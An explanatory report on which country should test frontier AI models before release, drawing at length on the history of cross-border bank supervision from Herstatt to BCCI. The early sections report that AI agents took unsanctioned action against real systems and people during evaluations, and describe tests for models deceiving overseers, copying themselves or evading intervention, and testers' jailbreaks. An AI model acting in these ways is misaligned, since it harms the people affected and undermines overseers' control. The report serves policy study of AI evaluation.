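# Which country should evaluate a frontier AI model that is trained in one country and used worldwide

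## What a pre-deployment evaluation is and why its location is disputed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests run on such a model before its developer releases it. Testers try to find out what dangerous things the model can do, how it behaves with little supervision, and how hard it is to get around its safeguards. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Since 2023, several governments have also set up evaluation bodies to test models. No treaty settles which of these bodies should test which model.

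Suppose a company in California trains a model and releases it on the same day to users in London, Seoul and Berlin. The British and South Korean governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, the US government has a testing centre, and Germany falls under the European Union's AI Office. Who should test the model before its release? The US could test it for everyone, or each of the others could insist on its own tests. The US could also test it while the others check its work and keep a right to object. Or they could all give the job to an international body.

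In this example the US is the home country, meaning the country whose authorities have primary power over the developer as a whole. This is normally where the company is based. The UK, South Korea and Germany are host countries, meaning other countries where people use the model. The location of the data centre does not determine the home country, since a company can rent computers anywhere. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because its headquarters are in London but its parent company is American. The US government treats it as American. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, counts it among "leading U.S. AI labs".

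Very few countries are home to a frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places most development in the United States and China. It treats even France and Canada, where the developers Mistral and Cohere are based, as below the frontier on estimated computing power. Every other country has to govern models made "by companies it cannot license or tax".

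### What the tests consist of

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four areas for evaluation: capabilities that a malicious user could exploit, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The department expected some of the evaluation of effects on society to wait until after release, when usage data and incident reports exist. The other three areas are the core of pre-release testing.

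Capability tests measure what a model can do when an evaluator tries hard to get it to succeed. The evaluator might give it hacking tasks of increasing length, or biology and chemistry problems relevant to weapons. Another design, the uplift study, compares what people achieve with and without the model's help. These results go out of date quickly. Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above that trend. The trend amounts to roughly a fivefold increase in a year, so a host country that relies on a test of last year's model knows little about what this year's can do.

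Behavioural tests check whether a model with a goal and some tools tends to deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself, or work around attempts to intervene. These tests carry risks, so whoever tests a frontier model also has to contain it. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the British institute and two developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

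In safeguard tests, evaluators act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or structuring a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. Above all, they look for a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of forbidden request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the British institute's testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, so the result is better read as a measure of how much effort an attack takes than as a pass or a fail.

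No evaluation body certifies a model as safe on the basis of such tests. The British body's founding document says that it does not aim to designate any system "safe" and that evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do. A tester may find no dangerous ability because the model lacks it, or because the tester lacked the skill, time or access to bring it out.

### What access the tests need

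*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the whole system, including the signals passing through the network, and retrain the model on new examples. The developer can offer many of the same tools through a controlled interface, so white-box access does not always require handing over the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model.

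At any of these grades, it matters a great deal whether the evaluator gets a version of the model without its usual refusals. If the public version declines a question about nerve agents, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or is refusing to. Removing the refusals and switching off the separate filters that screen inputs and outputs lets the evaluator test the model's underlying ability. The US centre studies models with safeguards reduced or removed, in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

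Evaluators also need time, and information about how the developer trained and tested the model. Charnock and colleagues found that the time allowed before release ranges from none to more than twenty working days. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher: black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

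Much of the dispute over location comes from the security risks of this access and the time and staff it requires. An evaluator with grey-box access might work out a model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets, and one with a version that lacks refusals could use it to mount a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage such risks with measures borrowed from other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms. That is plausible for a private auditor, but a non-disclosure agreement offers less protection against a foreign government, and each additional government that tests a model is another possible source of leaks. Evaluations also take time. If the four evaluation bodies in the opening example each took twenty working days, testing one after another would delay the release by sixteen weeks. If they all tested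 at once, the developer would need enough staff to support four evaluations.

According to the British founding document, only governments can evaluate matters of national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. But governments do not share such knowledge freely, so the argument supports testing by a government but does not establish which one.

### The main evaluation bodies

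The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments,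 which is relevant to a host country considering whether to rely on the centre's tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that the centre has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in early 2025. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

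The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which is legally binding, whereas the British and American bodies rely on voluntary agreements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links these organisations with their counterparts in countries such as Japan and South Korea. Its members work together on methods, but the network cannot require a developer to do anything.

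### Testing, publishing and stopping

People who argue that a country "should evaluate" a model may mean that it should have the power to get access to the model and test it, to publish the results, or to block, delay or set conditions on its release. A government can have one of these powers without the others.

The UK's institute, AISI, can test a frontier model but cannot stop its release. Its founding document described it as "not a regulator" with no responsibility for release decisions, and that is still true three years later. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a power to restrict or halt deployment among the things British law lacks. If AISI found a serious flaw just before a launch, it could warn the company and tell ministers, but the company would decide whether to go ahead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026),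 in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute also cannot compel a developer to share a model for testing, and its access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked American companies to hold new models back.

In the US, frontier models can be tested without the results being published. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to the US centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. ABC News reports that by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House has also withheld its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which was finished in August. NIST still publishes some material. Its draft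 guidance on uplift studies is open for public comment until February 2027, and its listings include items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that came out after the reported instruction. So the centre still seems willing to publish on foreign models. The missing reports are the ones that matter most to host countries such as Britain, South Korea and Germany, which learn very little from American tests if the results stay in Washington.

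A government can stop a release without going through an evaluation body. An executive order of June 2026 left American pre-release testing voluntary, and the testing centre has no power to stop a release. Yet CSIS notes that in the same month the US government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Some proposals would tie testing to the power to block a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the term "release gate regulation" for a system in which a regulator authorises high-risk models on the evidence of independent tests, and can require more tests or stronger safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK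 AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns against turning AISI into a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Developers who now cooperate freely might well become more guarded with an organisation that could block their product. The Ada Lovelace and Tony Blair institutes' positions are compatible if a separate regulator acts on AISI's findings.

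Britain is typical in lacking the power to stop a model's release. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that almost every evaluation body had no power to act on its results. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Who should test a model and who should be able to block it can therefore be separate questions. A host country might accept American test results, for example, and still want the right to keep a model off its own market.

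### Why the comparison is with banks

One thorough evaluation could in principle serve every country, because a model's abilities are largely fixed in training and are the same wherever people use it. The home country is best placed to demand that evaluation. But the harm may occur in a host country, whose government has no power over the developer and may never see the results.

Bank supervisors have argued over a very similar problem since 1974. An international bank is one firm with offices in many countries. Its home authorities can see the whole business but may care less about customers abroad, while each host country's authorities see only the local part, and a failure anywhere in the group can spread losses across borders. In 1975 supervisors first set out who was responsible for what in the Basel Concordat, and they have revised their rules several times since, usually after a bank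 collapsed in a way the rules had not covered. They now have half a century of experience with countries relying on each other's inspections, and AI has nothing comparable yet. The parallel is loose in at least one respect, because a foreign bank normally needs a licence to open an office and take deposits, whereas a developer can reach users in Seoul over the internet without setting up anything there. A host country therefore starts with less control over a model than over a bank.

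## Herstatt, Banco Ambrosiano and the first rules for sharing bank supervision

Banks expanded abroad much faster than their supervisors did. In 1965, thirteen American banks had foreign branches, which held about $9 billion in assets. By the end of 1974, 125 banks did, and their foreign branches held more than $150 billion, according to *International Banking*, a speech by a senior official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Debs 1975). Supervisors still looked mainly at business inside their own borders and had little contact with each other. A series of bank failures in 1974 led them to write their first rules for sharing supervision, which they rewrote after another failure in 1982.

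### The closure of Herstatt

Bankhaus Herstatt, of Cologne, was only the 35th biggest bank in Germany, as Norman (2015) notes in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. It traded heavily in foreign currencies, whose exchange rates had recently begun to float. Schenk (2021), in *The Development of International Correspondent Banking in the USA 1970–89*, describes how its seven traders hid their positions by using a cancel button to keep some transactions off the computer's daily printed list. In June 1974 losses of about 470 million marks came to light. The German authorities, who had investigated the bank in earlier years, spent several days looking for a rescuer without success.

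A New York bank that sold marks to Herstatt for dollars paid the marks in Frankfurt during the German day and received the dollars in New York some hours later. On the morning of Wednesday 26 June, Herstatt's trading partners paid their marks as usual. One of them, Morgan Guaranty of New York, delivered about 33 million marks and was due $13 million in return. The dollars were to come through Chase Manhattan, the correspondent bank that made Herstatt's payments in New York. That day Herstatt asked Chase to pay out about $352 million and told it to expect money from thirteen banks to cover this.

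The German authorities closed Herstatt at 3 pm according to Schenk, or at 3:30 according to Galati's *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (2002). Business in Germany was over for the day, but it was mid-morning in New York. Chase cancelled or recalled all of Herstatt's payments, so Morgan Guaranty, which had already paid its marks, got no dollars. Citibank sent an officer to Herstatt's Frankfurt office to collect what it was owed. According to a banker's recollection in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*, he found nobody there because the staff had gone to watch the World Cup.

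Galati puts the trades awaiting settlement with Herstatt at about $200 million. American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt Icon of Systemic Risk* (2011) puts losses to banks from New York to Singapore at $620 million. Part of the gap may come from forward contracts (trades agreed for a later date), which the banks had to replace but Galati's figure leaves out. Both sums were small compared with the international dollar payments that passed through New York every day, and the wider damage came from how the other banks responded.

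On Thursday many foreign banks told their New York correspondents to pay nobody until the matching money had arrived. Each payment a bank held back left another bank short, and by the following Monday almost no international dollar payments were moving. The New York Clearing House, the banks' association that ran the payment system, then released all the stored payments at once but let banks recall them the next morning. Chase recalled $16 million it had paid on behalf of a Milan bank, most of it on its way to Switzerland, and the three main Swiss banks stopped dealing with their New York correspondents in protest. Daily payments fell from $60 billion to $36 billion, according to a New York Fed memo cited by Schenk. Galati estimates a steeper drop of 60% over three days. According to Norman, the London merchant bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took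 half a day instead of five minutes.

Closing a bank at the end of the banking day made sense within Germany, because the day's mark payments had gone through. But the supervisor gave no weight to the dollar half of the same trades. New York's payment system accepted instructions until 8:30 p.m. German time, so waiting five or six more hours would probably have let many of the dollar payments go out.

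The German authorities do not seem to have favoured their own banks when dividing Herstatt's remaining assets. German banks eventually recovered 45% of their claims, foreign banks 55% and other creditors 65%, as Alford records in *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*. So a home authority can do serious harm abroad without any bias against foreigners, by closing a bank at a time that suits its own market.

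### The other failures of 1974

Franklin National Bank of New York, the twentieth largest bank in the United States, was far bigger than Herstatt. It lost $63.6 million in the first five months of 1974, much of it through unauthorised currency trading, according to Time's *Franklin National Fizzles Out*. The New York Fed lent it $1.7 billion to keep it open while the authorities looked for a solution. When the bank failed in October, the Fed took over its foreign exchange contracts so that trading partners at home and abroad would not face a second Herstatt. Debs called this step unprecedented and explained that dishonoured contracts would have disrupted the markets. The home authority protected foreign banks in this case, but it also had an obvious interest of its own in calm markets.

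Franklin also had a London branch, which made heavy losses. The British authorities could observe the branch's business, but it was legally part of an American bank, and the Fed eventually provided the support. Alford treats the case as an example of how confused the responsibilities were. The problem was harder with Israel-British Bank of Tel Aviv, which failed the same summer together with its London subsidiary. The subsidiary was a British company with an Israeli owner, and it was unclear which country's central bank should support it.

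There were gaps on the host side too. Federal regulators in the US had very little authority over foreign banks' branches, most of which operated under state law. Supervisors in London or Frankfurt therefore could not rely on federal regulators to watch their banks' American branches.

### The Basel Committee and the Concordat of 1975

In September 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, decided to set up a standing committee of supervisors, according to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024). The committee first met in February 1975 at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, according to its own history, and later became known as the Basel Committee. Its members came from the Group of Ten, Luxembourg and Switzerland. About half worked in bank supervision and half in central banks' foreign exchange departments,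 according to *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018).

The Committee never tried to become an international supervisor. Its first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, explained in a talk to bankers, *International co-operation in banking supervision* (Blunden, 1977), that banking was central to every country's economy, so its supervision would remain "a jealously guarded national prerogative". The Committee also considered an international reporting system for early warning of trouble, but rejected it because it would duplicate national systems and conflict with the law in many countries. Blunden had more confidence in supervisors who knew each other well enough to pass on unconfirmed rumours. He gave the example of a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud. When the group collapsed in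 1976, supervisors in four countries handled the collapse together, with little effect on the markets.

The Committee's first agreement, dated 26 September 1975, became known as the Basel Concordat. Its basic aim was that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision. The Committee added that the supervision should be adequate, "judged by the standards of both host and parent authorities", where the parent authority is the supervisor in the bank's home country. Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981) contains the full text.

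The agreement covered three kinds of establishment. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank. A subsidiary is a separate company, set up under the host country's law and controlled by one foreign bank. A joint venture is also a separate company, but two or more parents control it. For each kind, the Committee asked who should watch its liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time) and who should watch its solvency (whether it has enough assets to cover its debts).

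| Establishment | Liquidity (1975) | Solvency (1975) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Host first; home also concerned | Essentially home |
| Subsidiary | Host first; home may be concerned | Host first; home takes account of the parent bank's exposure |
| Joint venture | Host first; home may be concerned | Host first; home takes account of the parent banks' exposure |

The division mostly follows what each authority can see. A foreign office manages its cash under local rules and in local markets, and only a local supervisor can check it from day to day. But a branch has almost no capital of its own, so it is insolvent if the whole bank is, and only the home authority can examine the whole bank. A subsidiary has its own balance sheet, which the host can inspect. The home authority still has reason to worry about it, because a parent bank may feel morally bound to rescue a subsidiary even where the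 law does not require it.

All this required supervisors to share information across borders, but bank secrecy laws in many host countries stopped them from passing reports to the home authority. The Committee wanted those laws relaxed over time. It also wanted home supervisors to be able to inspect their banks' foreign offices themselves or, where the host would not allow that, to ask the host to inspect on their behalf. It suggested starting with branches, where the legal problems were smaller.

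The Committee wrote that clear-cut rules were impossible, and Blunden told his audience that the principles "barely comprise guidelines". The text stayed unpublished for more than five years, until his successor, Peter Cooke, released it in March 1981. Before then, bankers who had heard or read the 1977 talk knew roughly how supervisors had divided the work, but nobody outside official circles could check the wording.

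The Concordat also probably would not have made much difference to Herstatt. Most of Herstatt's international business ran through its head office in Germany, so the banks that lost money in New York were mainly its trading partners, and the American authorities had no Herstatt office to supervise. Even under a perfect division of duties between home and host countries, Germany would have been in charge and free to choose when to close the bank. According to Schenk, the minutes of the Committee's early meetings show that it paid little attention to the payments problem. Banks and central banks dealt with that problem separately and slowly. A system that settles both halves of a currency trade at the same time opened only in 2002, as Galati describes.

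If a foreign AI developer reaches a country only over the internet, that country has no local office to supervise. Its position is therefore closer to New York's in 1974 than to an ordinary host country's.

### Consolidated supervision

Under the 1975 agreement, if the host authority took the lead on a subsidiary's solvency and the home authority on the parent's, each might approve its own part while the group as a whole was weak. Consolidated supervision is meant to prevent this. The home authority adds up the group's worldwide business, leaves out what its parts owe each other or own in each other, and judges the total.

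In a made-up example, a bank has capital of 100 and total assets of 1,000, a ratio of 10%. Of those assets, 950 are loans and 50 are shares in a foreign subsidiary. The subsidiary uses that 50 as its own capital and makes loans of 500, so its ratio is also 10%. But the group has used the same 50 twice. As a whole, it has capital of 100 and loans of 1,450, a ratio of just under 7%. Neither supervisor would find this by looking only at the company in its own country.

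European supervisors had discussed consolidated supervision since 1972, and the Basel Committee proposed it in 1978, according to Amrein. In June 1979 the president of the Bank for International Settlements wrote to the supervisors on behalf of the governors, urging every country to adopt it. The Perugia papers from Ente Luigi Einaudi include a European Commission note on a draft law that would make consolidated supervision compulsory. The note lists Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands as already using it extensively. Italy, Luxembourg, Germany and Greece had no provision for it, although Italy and Germany were considering one. Within a year or so, Banco Ambrosiano failed, with operations in both Italy and Luxembourg.

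### Banco Ambrosiano's Luxembourg company

Banco Ambrosiano was a large private bank in Milan. Its Luxembourg subsidiary, Banco Ambrosiano Holding, borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from international banks. Much of the money went to the group's affiliates in Latin America and the Bahamas, and from there to shell companies that could not repay it. *Governor Ciampi and the "Ambrosiano case"* (Masera, 2020) dates the crisis from 1977 to the Milan bank's liquidation on 6 August 1982.

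The Italian authorities protected the depositors in Milan, and a new bank took over the business there. They refused to cover the debts of the Luxembourg company, which they regarded as foreign and outside their supervision. The Luxembourg authorities did not supervise it as a bank either, because under their law it was a holding company, one that exists mainly to own shares in others. The banks that had lent to it had assumed from its name that Ambrosiano, and perhaps the Bank of Italy, would back it.

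The 1975 table was little help. If the company counted as a banking subsidiary, Luxembourg had the first responsibility for both its liquidity and its solvency. If it did not count as a bank, the table did not apply and nobody had responsibility. The Committee had warned in 1975 that a gap could arise if the home authority classified an establishment as a bank and the host did not, but it did not say what either authority should then do. Consolidated supervision would have given the Bank of Italy a reason to ask about the Luxembourg company and its affiliates, though secrecy laws might still have made it hard to get answers.

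### The revision of 1983

In May 1983 the Committee issued a revised Concordat, the *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (Basel Committee, 1983). Masera says the Bank of Italy's handling of the Ambrosiano case contributed to the revision. The main reason the Committee gave was that the governors had accepted consolidated supervision since 1975. Both explanations are plausible, because the move to consolidation began well before Ambrosiano failed and the new passages on holding companies fit that case closely, although the text does not name it.

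The Committee said supervisors could not be fully satisfied about a bank unless they could examine "the totality of each bank's business worldwide". The home authority would therefore monitor the whole group's risks and capital. The Committee insisted that this did not reduce the host's duties, and it changed the division of work accordingly.

| Establishment | Liquidity (1983) | Solvency (1983) |
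|---|---|---|
| Branch | Host first, as an initial presumption; home oversees the whole bank | Primarily home; host monitors the branch's general soundness |
| Subsidiary | Host first; home takes account of the parent's commitments | Joint responsibility of home and host |
| Joint venture | Country of incorporation first | Normally country of incorporation; sometimes joint, especially where one bank dominates |

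The largest change was in responsibility for the solvency of subsidiaries, which had been mainly the host's and was now joint. Foreign exchange positions, the source of Herstatt's losses, also became a joint responsibility for all three kinds of establishment. In 1975 the Committee had hoped for supervision "without unnecessary overlapping", but by 1983 it described the duties of home and host as "both complementary and overlapping". Supervisors had come to accept some duplication to reduce the risk of missing problems, and the same trade-off arises when two governments want to test one AI model.

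The Committee also said that where a bank owns a holding company that in turn owns other businesses, as in the Ambrosiano group, the home authority should make sure that all of them are adequately supervised. If it cannot, it should not let the bank operate the holding company. Where a holding company heads the group and owns banks in several countries, there may be no parent bank and so no obvious home authority. The Committee asked the supervisors of those banks to coordinate, but did not put any one of them in charge.

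Both versions of the Concordat concern who supervises a bank, and the 1983 text expressly excludes central banks' role as lenders of last resort. So it would not have settled whether Italy or Luxembourg should pay Ambrosiano's creditors.

### The dual key

The 1975 Concordat called for supervision that satisfied both home and host supervisors, but did not explain what either could do if it was dissatisfied. Under the 1983 version, each judges the other's supervision and can act if it finds that supervision inadequate. This arrangement is usually called the dual key.

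The home authority starts by presuming that the host can do its job. If it has doubts, for example because the host does not classify the establishment as a bank, it has to find out whether the host can supervise the establishment, and a host that cannot should say so. If the host's supervision is inadequate, the home authority should either extend its own supervision to the foreign office as far as practicable or be prepared to discourage the bank from keeping the office open.

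If a host finds the home authority's supervision inadequate or absent, it should discourage the foreign bank from operating on its territory, or forbid the bank from doing so if the host has the power. It can also let the bank stay on specific conditions, which the Committee did not prescribe. For instance, a host might require a branch to keep more of its assets in the country.

Without consolidated supervision, a bank can avoid strict supervision by opening offices in places with weak rules. Supervisors at home may then relax their own rules to keep business, and standards fall everywhere. Supervisors called this a "competition in laxity", according to GAO's *International Banking* (1986), a review of the Committee by the auditors of the US Congress. Consolidated supervision makes the move less attractive because the home authority still counts the foreign business. The dual key also gives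 a home country with weak supervision a reason to improve it, since other countries may otherwise shut its banks out.

How well this works depends on whether each authority can tell good supervision from bad, but the Concordat set no minimum standard for adequate supervision, required no regular check, and named nobody to settle a disagreement. The host had the stronger power on paper, because it could ban a bank outright. But a ban is a drastic step against a bank that has not yet done anything visibly wrong, and some hosts lacked the legal power to impose one. GAO read the agreement as requiring a country to satisfy itself about the home authority's supervision before letting a foreign bank in. That would have been a useful rule, but the Committee only told a host what to do once it considered the supervision inadequate.

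The document also had no legal force. The Committee called its principles "recommended guidelines of best practices" and acknowledged that they were not necessarily part of its members' laws. Members undertook to work towards them with the means they had. Alford explains that the word "concordat" signalled that the document was not a treaty. The Committee reached its agreements by consensus and could not force any country to carry them out. Three years after the revision, GAO found that the Committee's unsettled issues still included the extent of consolidated supervision and the host country's responsibility for liquidity.

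The agreement's lack of legal force probably helped the supervisors reach it, since none of them had to ask a parliament first. The Basel Committee still lists the 1983 text as current. But a supervisor who ignored it faced no penalty, and the Committee recast some of its principles as minimum standards only in 1992, after the bank BCCI collapsed.

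## BCCI and the minimum standards of 1992

The revised Concordat of 1983 assumed that every international bank had a home authority that could see its whole business. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had no such authority. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972, and it spread to about 70 countries before supervisors closed it in July 1991. It had about a million depositors and, according to Accountancy Age's *Insolvency*, estimated debts of $17 billion. In 1992 the Basel Committee turned parts of the Concordat into four minimum standards, and the United States and the European Union wrote related rules into law.

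Two official inquiries into BCCI reported in 1992. Lord Justice Bingham examined how the British authorities had supervised the bank. *The BCCI Affair*, by US Senators Kerry and Brown (1992), covered both the bank and its supervisors. It was harsher on the Bank of England than Bingham was, though he had full access to the Bank's papers.

### A bank registered in two countries and run from a third

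The group's parent, BCCI Holdings, was a Luxembourg company that owned two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, and many smaller companies. The figures below come from BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) and a Commons speech by Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister (Hansard, 1992).

| Part of the group | Registered in | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI S.A. | Luxembourg | 47 branches in 13 countries, including the UK |
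| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | 63 branches in 28 countries |
| Other subsidiaries and affiliates | Various countries | 255 offices in about 30 countries |

Another set of Cayman companies, known as ICIC, was formally separate from the group but worked closely with it. BCCI did hardly any of its banking in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands. Abedi and his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, ran the business from London, and BCCI grew from four British offices in 1973 to 45 in 1977.

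Until 1987 the group also split its audit between two firms. Ernst & Whinney audited the Luxembourg bank and Price Waterhouse the Cayman one, and neither could examine the whole group. If the Luxembourg bank lent money to the Cayman bank, for example, Ernst & Whinney could confirm that the Cayman bank acknowledged the debt, but could not open that bank's books to see who had ultimately borrowed the money or whether they could repay it. According to Kerry and Brown's summary, neither firm objected to this arrangement for more than a decade.

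BCCI's managers paid little attention to these legal divisions, though supervisors and auditors had to respect them. The liquidators, whom the senators quote in their chapter *BCCI's Criminality*, found that the group had often acted as a single entity without recording which company was responsible for a transaction.

Kerry and Brown concluded that Abedi had designed the group to escape regulation. Bingham accepted that by 1992 a new bank could hardly take the same form, according to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1992). BCCI's structure predated any statutory system of bank supervision in Britain.

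### Why nobody was the home supervisor

BCCI's British offices were branches of a Luxembourg bank, so under the 1983 rules Luxembourg, as the home country, had the main responsibility for their solvency. But Luxembourg's supervisor told a British parliamentary committee that 98% of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction. According to Kerry and Brown's chapter on the regulators, it had no right to obtain BCCI's records in Britain. The Cayman Islands licensed the group's other main bank but, in the senators' account, did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and let Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, where it was registered, take the lead in supervising it.

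In 1985 the Luxembourg authorities tried to hand over the job of supervising BCCI. They suggested that the Bank of England require BCCI to put its British business into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank the lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later explained to MPs: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

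From a single authority's point of view, Quinn's answer is understandable, because a supervisor that takes charge of a bank it cannot understand will get the blame when the bank fails. But the refusal left Luxembourg in charge, and Luxembourg was even less able to regulate BCCI.

In December 1985 the Bank of England's examiners spent a week in BCCI's London treasury, apparently their first such visit. One of them wrote in a memo afterwards that the real head office was on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street, where Abedi and his colleagues managed assets of $15 billion, and that "the Bank of England are effectively the prime supervisors of BCCI". The official proposed offering BCCI a British company and a higher legal status if it moved its central offices out of London, and did not recommend that the Bank take on the role of prime supervisor.

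### What supervisors knew before 1990

Outsiders could see the problem with BCCI's structure long before anyone proved fraud. In the mid-1970s a young Pakistani of modest means applied to buy a New York bank, and John Heimann, New York State's bank supervisor, found that BCCI was behind the application. BCCI had two auditors, no central supervisor and no consolidated accounts, so nobody could work out its true condition. Heimann stopped the application. The 1983 Concordat later recommended this kind of refusal to hosts under its dual key.

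Despite the refusal, BCCI secretly bought American banks through nominees who posed as the real owners. Kerry and Brown count four such banks, operating in seven states and the District of Columbia. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved the purchase of the one that became First American, after the buyers and their lawyers assured it that BCCI was neither funding nor directing the deal. A host's power to refuse entry is much less useful if the host cannot check what applicants tell it.

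The Bank of England took half-measures against BCCI, blocking new branches in 1978 and, in 1980, refusing it full banking status but licensing it to take deposits. Bingham thought the law obliged the Bank to refuse a licence to any group whose structure prevented the Bank from finding out how the group did business. He also accepted that nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice in 1979, when Parliament passed the Banking Act. The Act let the Bank rely largely on a foreign authority's approval.

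In 1987 Luxembourg persuaded the other authorities to form a supervisory college, a standing group of the supervisors responsible for one international bank. Its first members were Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. It first met in April 1988, according to Kerry and Brown, or in May, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991). By then BCCI had appointed Price Waterhouse as its sole auditor, so the members could at least discuss one set of accounts.

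At the college's first meeting, the supervisors heard about very large loans to a few borrowers, including First American's supposed owners. Bingham found that they did not examine the loans in detail or ask for a timetable to reduce them. They also considered inviting Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands and perhaps the United States to join. Naqvi objected that such a large college would be unmanageable and said he would prefer a single supervisor for the whole group. Kerry and Brown suspect another motive, because the Federal Reserve would have recognised the First American loans as evidence of BCCI's secret ownership.

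In spring 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any particular action, and the auditors signed the accounts again. The college had improved the flow of information, but its members did not have to act on that information.

### From the auditors' warning to the closure

On 18 April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful" and that it could not tell how far the fraud went. The Bank of England chose a rescue, in which the government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family had billions at stake, agreed to put in $1.2 billion and guarantee the losses. The supervisors in London and Luxembourg let BCCI continue, and Price Waterhouse signed the accounts once more. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Governor of the Bank of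 England, later told MPs that fraud turns up in banks from time to time, and that Britain would have "rather fewer banks" if supervisors closed one over every isolated case.

The rescue made BCCI even harder to supervise. The Bank of England agreed to let BCCI move its headquarters, senior staff and records to Abu Dhabi, and investigators in London and New York later struggled to reach them. The Bank of England also withheld details of the First American loans from the Federal Reserve, which had asked for them. Kerry and Brown estimate that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. By early 1991 the plan was to split BCCI into three banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, which would again have divided it among several supervisors.

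Kerry and Brown describe the Bank of England as an inadvertent partner in a cover-up. Bingham found no cover-up, conspiracy or bad faith, but concluded that the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long and should have followed up its leads. The two inquiries largely agree about who knew what, and differ more over motive. Either way, depositors who trusted BCCI with their money after April 1990 did not know what supervisors knew.

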